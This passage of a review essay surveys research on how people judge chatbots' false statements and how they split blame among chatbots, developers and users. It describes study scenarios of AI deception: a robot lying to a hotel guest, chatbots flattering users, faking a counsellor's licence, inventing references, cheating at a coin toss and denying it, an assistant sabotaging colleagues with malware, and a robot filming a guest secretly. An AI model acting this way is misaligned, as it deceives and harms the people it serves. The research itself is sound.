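| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | 109 | 3.56 |
| Relevance | Keep to the point | 471 | 2.86 |

The breaches of Quality received the highest average rating. One user gave 5 out of 5 to the statement that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours away by car. Another asked for the weather in Mordor, not knowing that it is a fictional place in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard and reported the weather in Vidor, Texas, and also got a 5.

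Seven cases are too few to show that people forgive false statements, and the user who asked about Mordor never noticed the error. Panfili and colleagues think users trusted Alexa because they imagined it searching the internet, and suggest that people may expect more truth from an AI than from a human. One user failed three times to find out who held a baseball team's home-run record, and concluded that the statistic might not exist.

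The results on relevance rest on many more cases. Users gave low ratings when Alexa answered a question they hadn't asked, and one said a forecast for Portland instead of Seattle would get a 2, even though such a forecast could be true. In the gate study, every version of the answer names a gate, so the study can't show how much people care about truth compared with getting an answer to their question. Alexa in 2019 was much less capable of conversation than current chatbots, and people used it mostly for short requests.

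### Whether chatbots assert anything

The Alexa users sometimes spoke of the device as if it were making an effort, saying things such as "She tried". Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as a speaker. If its answers aren't assertions, they can't break a norm of assertion, whatever users think.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only on text doesn't meet the first requirement, but further training to give correct answers may change that. Butlin and Viebahn think people still can't sanction a model with this extra training.

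On this account, as Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings and, after enough reports, cleans and recalibrates itself. The reports are not sanctions, because the thermometer has no interests that they could harm. Butlin and Viebahn think that training on human ratings may make chatbots sensitive to their credibility in a similar way. But they see little reason to believe that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, and so little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for them.

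Williams and Bayne take this objection seriously. They also consider three others, that chatbots don't understand their own sentences, that they have no beliefs or intentions, and that they don't keep track of what their listeners think. But they also note that chatbots behave much more like speakers than a thermometer does. A chatbot can defend a statement when a user challenges it, give reasons for it, and withdraw it. It can also switch from stating facts to writing fiction. Researchers worry about false sentences in a factual answer but not about ones in a short story, which suggests that they already treat some outputs as statements of fact.

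One compromise is to treat a chatbot as speaking for someone else. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. Williams and Bayne object that in such cases it is clear whom the speaker represents. That is plausibly true of an airline's own chatbot, but harder to say of a general-purpose one. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots' statements "proto-assertions", an intermediate category based on how the capacity for assertion develops.

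People may hold chatbots to a norm of assertion even if Butlin and Viebahn are right. Graham argues that the norm is at least a social norm, an expectation that members of a community share and enforce on one another. People can extend such an expectation to something that their disapproval can't hurt. They also have a practical reason to do so, since a passenger who acts on a chatbot's answer needs it to be as reliable as an employee's.

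The comparison with a thermometer also offers another explanation for the gate study's results. People judge a thermometer by whether its reading is correct, not by whether a wrong reading was justified. If participants thought of the chatbot as an instrument, they were applying a standard for tools when they demanded correct information, not a stricter norm for speakers. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants whether the chatbot was permitted to give its answer, a question that makes little sense about a thermometer.

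## Whether people see a lie, a mistake or a malfunction

A passenger who finds the answer "Gate 42" unacceptable may also wonder why the chatbot gave it. If the chatbot had the right gate and gave another one on purpose, it lied. If it relied on an old schedule, it made a mistake, and if a software fault filled in a random number, it malfunctioned. The answer is the same in all three cases, so the passenger has to guess the explanation.

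Whether people see a false statement as a lie, a mistake or a malfunction affects what they do next, since they blame a liar but ask someone to repair a faulty machine. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) distinguishes functional badness, such as errors and breakdowns, from moral badness, which breaks a moral norm. People can see the same event either way. When a system gives no answer, for example, one user may see a fault and another a refusal.

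### A robot that knows the truth

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested which features of a statement make people call it a lie. They wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The speaker's belief most affected whether participants called the statement a lie, and actual falsity affected it least. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a true statement that they believed was false, 70% of participants still said the speaker had lied. Most later studies of English-speaking adults agree, although a 2015 study co-written by Turri supports the view that a lie must be false.

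In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply the same concept to a machine. He recruited 399 people online in the United States and analysed the answers of 333, after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers.

In his scenario, Ken is a receptionist at a London hotel. He knows the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want anyone to disturb her. One Monday afternoon, a guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office but replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

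Kneer varied two details. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Mary was either in her office, which made Ken's statement false, or had just gone out without his knowledge, which made it true by luck. Each participant read one of the four versions and answered three yes-or-no questions: whether Ken lied, intended to deceive the guest, and actually deceived the guest. The table's figures for the last two questions are calculated from the regression coefficients that Kneer reports.

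| Participants who said that Ken... | Human, false | Robot, false | Human, true by luck | Robot, true by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

When the statement was false, participants judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was true by luck, most still said that Ken had lied, although few thought he had deceived anyone. The 11-point gap between human and robot in that case was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), but only 143 people read the versions with a true statement, too few to rule out a real difference of that size.

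Participants did judge the robot differently on one question. When the statement was true by luck, they were significantly less likely to say that the robot intended to deceive the guest. About a fifth said it had no such intention, even though they had read that it believed one thing and said the opposite. Some people may be less likely to see a purpose in a machine's statement when it does no harm, but the experiment didn't test this.

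Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot). They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true. Psychologists call this moral luck, because the outcome changes the blame even though the speaker's intention was the same. The experiment doesn't show whether participants blamed the robot because they saw a mind in it.

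When the statement was false, slightly more people said Ken had lied than said he intended to deceive. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some participants saw what philosophers call an indifferent lie, in which the speaker says something they believe is false without caring whether the listener believes it. Ken may have just wanted the guest to go away. If the reviewer is right, some people will call a statement a lie without thinking the speaker was trying to deceive anyone.

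People who say a robot "lied" or "intended" something may be speaking loosely, as when they say a car refuses to start. Kneer cites an earlier experiment of his in which participants could say either that an AI system had knowledge or that it had "knowledge" in scare quotes. Most rejected the version in scare quotes. That experiment concerned knowledge, so people might still use "lie" more loosely. In another of his studies, participants accepted that a picture made by an AI system was art, but denied that the system wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. People may therefore attribute a mental state to a machine in one situation but refuse to do so in another.

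A more serious problem with applying the hotel experiment to chatbots is that participants knew what Ken thought and why he would want to keep the guest away. Airlines don't tell passengers what their chatbots think. If participants had read only that a robot wrongly told a guest the manager was out, they might have supposed that its copy of her calendar was out of date. Kneer also didn't ask them whether the robot had malfunctioned.

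The results show that people readily call a machine's statement a lie once they know the machine believed the opposite, but not how often users think a chatbot believes the opposite of what it says.

### When people have to guess the intent

Banks interviewed 28 people, most of them not AI experts, and showed them seven invented ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. In the one representing dishonesty, a user asks for help with a holiday in Hawaii, and the chatbot recommends a hotel inside a volcano, describes rainbow-coloured sand, and mentions a rare flying dog that brings gifts to people whose smell it likes.

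Fifteen participants called this behaviour bad. Nine had mixed views, often because they found the conversation funny or thought the user could tell that the claims were untrue. The remaining four called it good because they found the chatbot creative and helpful, and hadn't noticed that its claims were false.

Banks then grouped the reasons that participants gave for calling the behaviour bad. The most common, given by 11 participants, was that the chatbot had said something untrue without meaning to. Five spoke of lying, misleading or failing to admit a known falsehood, but all five were also among the 11 who described an unintended error. Either they were undecided, or they used words such as "lying" to mean only that the chatbot had said something false. A yes-or-no question like Kneer's can't distinguish these possibilities.

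More people suspected a malfunction in another conversation, where a user asks for help structuring a paper and the chatbot recommends chaos and contradiction, calling logical consistency "a prison". Eleven participants thought something was wrong with the system itself, for example that someone had hacked it or trained it badly. One said it had "gone haywire". People seem to suspect a fault more readily when a chatbot talks nonsense than when it gives a false travel tip, perhaps because it is hard to see what anyone could gain from nonsense.

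These conversations were much stranger than most chatbot errors. A claim about a flying dog is so obviously false that it hardly seems like a serious attempt to deceive, whereas a wrong gate number could be a lie, a mistake or a fault. Banks also told participants that the conversations were invented, and analysed the interviews alone. The counts show which explanations people give, but are too small to show how common each is.

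For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues asked people about their experiences with ChatGPT. "Banal deception" is the media scholar Simone Natale's term for when a technology with no intentions of its own misleads people because its design plays on their mental shortcuts, such as treating a talking machine as a person.

The researchers surveyed 220 users in the United Kingdom and the United States who had all said beforehand that ChatGPT had given them deceptive answers. Participants could choose more than one type of deceptive answer.

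| Type of "deceptive" answer | Participants who reported it |
|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 54% |
| Outdated | 47% |
| Factually inaccurate | 40% |
| Misleading in what it implied | 27% |
| A fabricated story | 16% |

Few people would call the two most common types lies. A textbook can be oversimplified and outdated without anyone accusing its author of dishonesty. The researchers wrote the list themselves, so it partly reflects their broad use of the word "deceptive".

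Half the participants held ChatGPT's designers responsible for its misleading answers, while 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. After receiving such answers, 54% went on using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

In early 2024, the researchers interviewed 12 of these people. Nine said that ChatGPT had no consciousness and so did not deceive anyone intentionally. One engineer said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." A solicitor accepted that people could train an AI system to mislead and that such a system might count as deceptive, but didn't think this described ChatGPT.

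Only six of the interviewees suggested why ChatGPT gives false answers. One blamed errors in its training data, another thought it sometimes misread the question, and three thought it tries to produce answers that sound right, whether or not they are. On this last view, a false answer isn't quite a lie, a mistake or a malfunction, because the system is doing what it normally does. Philosophers use the word "bullshit" for speech that shows no concern for the truth, and Zhan and colleagues apply it to ChatGPT.

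All 12 interviewees had agreed that ChatGPT gave them "deceptive" answers, which was a condition for joining the survey, but three quarters denied that it meant to deceive. A high score for "deceptive" on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that users think a chatbot lied to them.

The interviews may also understate how often people feel that a chatbot has lied. Someone who has just lost an hour to an invented reference may think "it lied to me", then give a calmer account when a researcher asks who was responsible. Interviewees could blame old training data because ChatGPT at the time often lacked information about recent events. Users may find that excuse less convincing now that chatbots can search the web.

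### What makes an error look like a lie

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how people recognise what they call dark patterns, which are ways of answering that steer users, by design or not, towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt. The researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about 11 situations, each with one manipulative and one neutral answer to the same request. Participants first said whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive.

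Whether participants noticed manipulation depended heavily on the pattern. When the chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending products on Amazon, 31 of the 34 noticed it, but only 17 did when the chatbot flattered the user. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because participants could compare the two answers and the question they were asked mentioned deception.

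Participants who perceived no manipulation often thought the chatbot was behaving normally. Some took long-winded answers for thoroughness and flattery for politeness. Others noticed something odd but assumed that chatbots work that way, and one suggested that a "technical issue" might be the cause. Friendly falsehoods are a special case because people also tell each other white lies to spare feelings.

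Seeing a better answer could change a participant's mind. In one situation, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot praises their courage. One participant found this "heart-warming", but after reading the neutral answer, which advised the user to talk to a doctor, she said she felt "deceived by the first answer".

Evidence of what the speaker believed should matter most in making people see an apparent mistake as a lie. Coleman and Kay's experiment supports this for human speakers. The evidence for machines is less direct, because Kneer varied whether the statement was true but told every participant that Ken believed the opposite of what he said. Measuring the effect of belief would also require a version in which the robot thinks that Mary has gone out.

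Chatbot users rarely get such evidence. The closest thing may be the written reasoning that some chatbots display before an answer. If a passenger read there that the flight leaves from gate 17, and the chatbot then answered "Gate 42", the passenger might well call it a lie. This is conjecture, because none of the studies here showed participants such reasoning.

Invented sources and credentials are easier for users to spot. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number. Twenty-nine of the 34 participants recognised this as manipulative, and one said, "that's deception". Another chatbot supplied academic references that didn't exist. One participant said that it was "hallucinating", which suggests an error, but also that it was "making things up to look authoritative", which attributes a motive to it.

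Participants also assigned responsibility differently in the two situations. For the false counsellor, 22 named the company and 8 the model. For the invented references, 11 named the company and 13 the model. Participants may have seen the false licence as something a company had designed, and the invented references as a familiar flaw of language models. However, the situations differed in many other ways, including the harm a false counsellor could do.

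An experiment in *The Concept of Fake News*, a paper by Miklós Kürthy and Kneer, supports the idea that a false source matters in its own right. According to HERA's summary, participants were more likely to call a report fake news if its content was false or if it deceived readers about its source. A deceptive source could have this effect even when the content was true.

The experiment shows that people can object to a deceptive source separately from false content. If people judge chatbots the same way, an invented reference could make a correct answer seem dishonest. But the experiment was about news, where readers can suspect a person of planting the story, and calling something fake news isn't the same as calling it a lie. The summary also gives no effect sizes.

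The same paper found that political differences in what people call fake news largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how reliable participants thought the source was. People seemed to share the same concept of fake news but trust different sources. None of these studies tested whether this applies to chatbots, but users may likewise agree on what a lie is and still disagree about a particular false answer because some already distrust the company behind the chatbot.

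A motive can also make a false statement look deliberate. In another of the conversations that Banks used, the chatbot offers a coin toss to a user who has no subscription. The user gets another answer if they win and donates to a charity for AI welfare if they lose. The chatbot wins three times in a row and insists that it would never cheat. Thirteen of the 28 participants described this as trickery, manipulation, cheating or something similar, whereas only five used such words about the holiday in Hawaii.

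People may have judged the two cases differently because the chatbot could gain from the coin toss but had nothing obvious to gain from inventing a flying dog. However, the winning streak and the denial were also suspicious. Motive also seems to have mattered in the dark-pattern interviews, where participants objected to product recommendations and a politically slanted answer about an election because they saw an agenda behind them.

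Kneer's experiment can't show how much motive matters, because Ken had the same reason to mislead the guest in every version. Kneer suggests that more people might have seen an intention to deceive if Ken had more clearly stood to gain from the lie, but he didn't test this. When people suspect a motive behind what a commercial chatbot says, it is often the company's. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study thought the company had made the model behave as it did on purpose. A user who believes this may think the company is deceiving them without thinking the chatbot is lying.

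The evidence is weakest on how people judge a chatbot that repeats a false statement after the user has challenged it. In the Hawaii conversation, the user asks whether the claims are real, and the chatbot stands by them. One of Banks's participants said, "it feels like it's making fun of me for asking if it's real". Another said the chatbot seemed to be "gaslighting the user" (trying to make someone doubt their own judgement).

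Among the ChatGPT users whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed, five said its answers didn't improve when they corrected it, while four said the answers improved after they gave it explicit instructions. One user who kept adding instructions said, "It seemed to get confused". The remark appears next to complaints about image generation, so it may concern a picture rather than a factual claim. Still, it shows that people can take repeated failure as a sign of incompetence.

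The chatbot's manner may explain the difference. A chatbot that cheerfully insists on a flying dog seems to be mocking the user, while one whose answers get worse with every correction seems unable to do the task. Researchers could test this with the airport example. The passenger would object that the departure board shows gate 17, and the chatbot would admit the error, repeat "Gate 42", or repeat it and cite an announcement that doesn't exist. Participants would then say whether the chatbot's behaviour was a lie, a mistake or a malfunction, without being told what the chatbot believed.

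## How people divide blame between the chatbot, its maker and the user

A traveller who misses a flight because a chatbot gave the wrong gate number can blame the chatbot, the company that built its model, the airline or themselves. They might also blame an employee who forgot to update the gate data.

Blaming the chatbot, its maker or the user need not excuse the others. If two guards forget to check the same door, each can be fully to blame for the burglary that follows. The law can also hold several parties responsible. Killoran and Park (2026) explain in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that developers can face product liability claims, organisations that deploy a system can face negligence claims, and a user's carelessness can count against them.

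Participants can blame every party completely when an experiment has them rate each one on a separate scale. They can't when they divide blame with a slider between two parties, because any blame they take off one goes to the other.

### Responsibility gaps and retribution gaps

Some philosophers think that machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. They call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, arguing from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict, so they have little control over what it does. Blaming the system itself seems to make no sense either.

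In a well-known 2007 example, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a harm but there is no fitting target. He worried that people would then turn on the wrong target, such as a programmer who had taken every reasonable precaution. He also thought manufacturers could exploit the gap by steering blame towards the robot.

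*Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people intuitively feel should be assigned. By this definition, a gap exists only if people feel strongly that someone is responsible.

Other philosophers deny that such gaps exist, often arguing that some human supervises the machine. Another view is that AI creates the opposite problem, too many responsible parties. A chatbot's wrong gate number seems to fit that view better than Sparrow's aircraft does. Airlines and developers know that chatbots sometimes give false answers, so they can hardly claim that such an error was unforeseeable.

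In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) tested how ordinary people judge Sparrow's case. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read that a general sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that the pilot bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility separately, from 1 to 7.

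Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. But they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one (d = 0.89, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human (d = 0.65). The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together barely differed between the two versions (d = 0.16, not statistically significant).

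Participants didn't give both parties low ratings, so they weren't acting as if nobody was responsible. On average, they rated the AI pilot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although not reliably so in Japan. Anyone who thinks a machine can't be morally responsible has to regard this as misplaced blame.

Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but this depends on whom those humans are compared with. Participants held a general who had sent an AI pilot less responsible for the AI's crime than they held a human pilot for the same crime. But they blamed that general more than they blamed a general who had sent a human pilot.

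Kneer, Loi and Christen (2025), in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, found the same pattern in a broader set of experiments, with 1,276 people and five areas of AI use. To compare trust fairly, they described AI systems that were as capable as a human expert. Otherwise, someone might trust a doctor more than an AI system simply because they think the doctor is better at diagnosis.

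When the AI system and the human were equally able, about half the participants trusted them equally, though the results varied considerably between areas. Participants held human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, but blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. Kneer, Loi and Christen conclude that ordinary people see no responsibility gap. They also think retribution gaps are a real possibility, since people look for someone to blame even when some philosophers think nobody deserves blame.

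An airline is the nearest thing its own chatbot has to a supervisor. If these results carry over, travellers would blame the airline more for a chatbot's wrong answer than for an employee's. A general-purpose chatbot has no such supervisor, so people could blame its developer or the user. The developer seems more likely to be blamed, because respondents to Zhan and colleagues' survey blamed ChatGPT's designers far more often than its users.

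### Whether people blame machines more or less than humans

The results on pilots and experts suggest that people blame a machine less than a human who does the same thing. Other experiments had different results. People who read Kneer's hotel story blamed a lying robot about as much as a lying human. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reviews further conflicting evidence. In some studies, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. In others, they were less outraged by discrimination by an AI system than by a person, and blamed service robots less than the firms that used them.

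Part of the conflict may come from differences in who did something wrong. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, addressed this in three studies with 628 people. Participants read about a human and a machine that acted independently of each other in driving, medicine and the military. In the first two studies, they blamed the one that had broken a norm more than the one that had followed it, whether the norm-breaker was the human or the machine. In the third, blame for one party reduced blame for the other.

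This is compatible with the war-crime experiment, in which a general had sent the pilot, so participants reluctant to blame a machine could blame the general. In Meier and colleagues' stories, neither party was in charge of the other.

Participants in those studies could tell who had broken a norm, but outsiders often can't tell whether a human or an AI system caused a problem. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign responsibility in that situation in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but did not establish which member was at fault.

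The first member of the team was always human, and the second was either a human or an AI system. In some versions, participants imagined that they were the first member. Participants divided responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average share given to the first member.

| Study and person judged | Partner was human | Partner was an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, participant | 41 | 48 |
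| Study 2, employee (serious harm) | 51 | 65 |
| Study 2, employee (minor harm) | 54 | 65 |
| Study 3, participant | 48 | 59 |
| Study 4, employee | 55 | 64 |
| Study 4, participant | 45 | 56 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points larger when the partner was an AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility. They did not preregister their four studies, but the effect appeared in all of them, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

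Participants were less willing to pass responsibility on to an AI partner than to a human colleague, even when they were judging themselves, although people usually try to avoid blame. In the first study, participants with an AI partner still gave themselves slightly less than half the responsibility.

Participants disagreed a good deal, which these averages don't show. In the version of Study 2 with serious harm, the ratings for two humans stayed fairly close to an even split, with a standard deviation of 11 points. When one partner was an AI system, the standard deviation was 23 points.

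Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how much freedom of choice each team member seems to have. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague. In the second study, this difference statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point increase in the human's share. However, participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI system to fit the blame they had just assigned.

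The sliders also didn't let participants blame the bank or the company that built the AI system. Anyone who thought that a machine can't be responsible had to blame the human teammate. If participants could have blamed the bank, they might have blamed the teammate less.

People assign blame differently when the AI system clearly made the harmful choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human who set a harmless goal and an AI system that used illegal means to reach it. They blamed the AI system more than the human and judged that it did more to cause the outcome.

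*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) likewise reports that, for identical harm, participants blamed people who were driving a car more than people who were using an autonomous one. As the human became less involved, participants shifted blame to other parties.

Most of these results fit the explanation that people blame whoever seems to have made the choice that led to the harm, and tend to assume it was the human when they can't tell. If so, people would put little blame on a traveller who gets the wrong gate from an airline's chatbot, because the traveller only decided to believe the answer. They would blame a travel agent more for getting the wrong gate from a chatbot and passing it on to a client. These are predictions, because the experiments were about bombs, loans and car accidents rather than false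 statements.

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* summarises experiments on AI assistants by Louis Longin and colleagues. Participants strongly perceived the assistants as tools, yet saw even basic ones as sharing responsibility with the human user. Assistants that played an active part got more credit than blame. Participants seem to have treated the assistants as an unusual kind of tool, since people don't normally hold a car responsible for an accident.

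### When a professional relies on AI

People often get advice from a professional who uses AI, and have to judge both the professional and the AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser did not notice at first. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book or by asking an AI tool, or the tool flagged it without being asked. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

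Participants who saw the adviser miss the problem trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. Their trust in the AI tool hardly changed, even though it had caught the error. Whether the adviser had asked for the tool's help made no significant difference.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then ran a similar experiment with a medical task. The 166 participants watched a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician's errors again lowered ratings of the technician without significantly affecting trust in the AI system.

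How the technician used AI mattered more than how the adviser used it. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI system monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked for its help, and 4.6 without AI. These figures average over scans with and without errors. The experiment didn't test why the ratings differed, but patients may find it reassuring that a machine is checking every step.

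In both experiments, the AI system was always right, so participants had no reason to trust it less. The results suggest that people give an AI system little credit for correcting a professional. They don't show whom people blame when a chatbot misleads a professional, for example by inventing a court case that a lawyer then cites. The researchers also measured trust rather than blame, and a patient may lose confidence in a nervous trainee without thinking the trainee did anything wrong.

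In *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), participants considered human experts less capable than equivalent AI systems but more morally trustworthy. This may be one reason why people still blame the professional most. They may expect the human to answer for the advice even if they think the AI is better at producing it.

### Perceived mind as a reason for blaming the chatbot

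People who see a mind in an AI system may blame it instead of the company behind it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a news item about a 2024 study by Joo, describes an experiment based on real incidents, such as software that added racist labels to photos. Participants said how much they blamed the AI, the programmer, the company or the government. Some descriptions gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby.

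Participants who saw a more human-like mind in the AI system tended to blame it more and, when they had to divide blame among the parties, to blame the company less. Joo warns that this could let people use AI as a scapegoat. A company that gives its chatbot a human name and backstory might escape some of the blame for the chatbot's errors.

This can be consistent with the bank studies, where perceived mind did not explain why people blamed the human teammate, because the two sets of studies made different comparisons. Joo compared people who saw more of a mind in an AI system with people who saw less, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Seeing a mind in a chatbot could increase the blame it gets without explaining why a human gets even more.

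The studies also differed in who else participants could blame. Joo's participants could move blame between an AI system and a large company, while those in the bank studies had to choose between an AI system and either an employee or themselves. Researchers could combine the two designs by telling participants about a chatbot's false answer and asking them to rate separately how much they blame the chatbot, its developer, the business that deployed it and the user. They could then see whether people who blame a human-like chatbot more also blame the company less.

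Killoran and Park agree that AI systems can't be responsible for anything and that blaming them can protect the people who built them. But they argue that institutions can learn from such blame. Someone who says "I don't know how it works" is pointing to a lack of transparency. A complaint like "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the organisation has given the system too much authority. When people call an AI system unethical, they think it has broken a moral rule, and a technical repair may not be enough.

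A complaint about the airline's chatbot could be useful in this way. A traveller might say, "The chatbot sent me to the wrong gate and there was nobody to ask." The first half is about the chatbot, but the second is about the airline's decision to leave the desk unstaffed. Killoran and Park argue this in an opinion article, and have not yet shown that organisations that study complaints this way make fewer errors.

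### Blame that spreads to other AI systems and to news publishers

A person who blames one chatbot may also think worse of others. Manoli and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 720 people in the United States read about a workplace assistant, which was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to give itself an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

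Participants who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. They thought the other assistants were more likely to act immorally, less likely to act well, and less deserving of moral concern. The effect on opinions of the other assistants was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs or humans in general. Sabotage by an AI lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human didn't lower their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AI systems as more similar to one another than humans are. Participants in this experiment judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, so greater anger at the AI can't explain the double standard.

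Deliberate sabotage is very different from an ordinary error such as a wrong gate number. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues that come closer to that kind of error. More than 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI system's failure affected their views of other AI systems more than a human's failure affected their views of other humans. If the same is true of chatbots, a developer could lose some of its users' confidence because of a competitor's mistakes.

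People may also blame the publisher whose article a chatbot gets wrong. Many people now ask chatbots about the news, and the chatbots often summarise articles by publishers such as the BBC. BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News*, which surveyed 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom in May 2025, found that people blame news providers as well as AI developers for errors they see in AI news summaries, even if the AI assistant alone made the mistake.

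According to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, 36% of those surveyed said AI providers should ensure accuracy and quality. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post quoting the BBC's findings, adds that 42% would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. That 42% were predicting their own reactions, and in practice some might not remember which publisher the chatbot had named. The BBC also has an interest in the subject because its own reputation is at risk.

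Respondents seem to think that more than one party can be responsible. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, which covers the use of AI across the media, found that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern it. They still hold media brands directly responsible.

Blaming a publisher for a chatbot's summary conflicts with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, because a newspaper can't correct what a chatbot says about its articles. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC have called for publishers to have more control over whether and how AI assistants use their content.

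Readers may have a more practical reason to suspect the publisher, since they can't tell from a chatbot's summary alone who made the error. If a chatbot attributes a false claim to the BBC, the error could be in the original article or only in the summary. Readers could check by opening the article, but people seldom click on a chatbot's references, so many would never find out.

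## How the conversation changes the judgement

A traveller who asks a chatbot for a gate number wants a fact and will act on it. People also ask chatbots for fiction or comfort, where a false sentence serves a different purpose. If a user asks for a short story and the chatbot writes that the last flight to Paris left from gate 42, it hasn't misinformed anyone about a flight. If a nervous passenger asks whether turbulence ever injures people and the chatbot says it never does, the answer is false, but some people might excuse it as kindness.

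Sanford Goldberg argues that the grounds a speaker needs for a statement depend on what each party can reasonably expect. This suggests that people will judge these conversations differently. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly with robots.

### Facts, comfort and fiction

People seem strict when the question is factual. In the airport-gate study, participants accepted only completely correct information from the chatbot.

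People can be more forgiving when a machine lies to spare someone pain. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 498 people who had each read one of three stories about a robot. The stories follow Danaher's classification of robot deception, in which a robot can misrepresent the outside world, hide an ability it has, or pretend to have a feeling or ability it lacks.

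In the first story, a robot helps look after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago, but tells her he will be home soon. In the second story, a robot housekeeper secretly films a guest in a holiday rental while it cleans. In the third story, a robot that can't feel anything helps a shop worker carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. She takes pity on it and asks someone else to help her.

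Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether it was deceptive at all.

| What the robot did | Approval | Deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to spare Maria pain | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Pretended to be in pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| Filmed a guest secretly | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

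Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned pain, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. People can therefore see two acts as similarly deceptive and still accept one of them. A questionnaire about deceptiveness alone would not have measured this difference.

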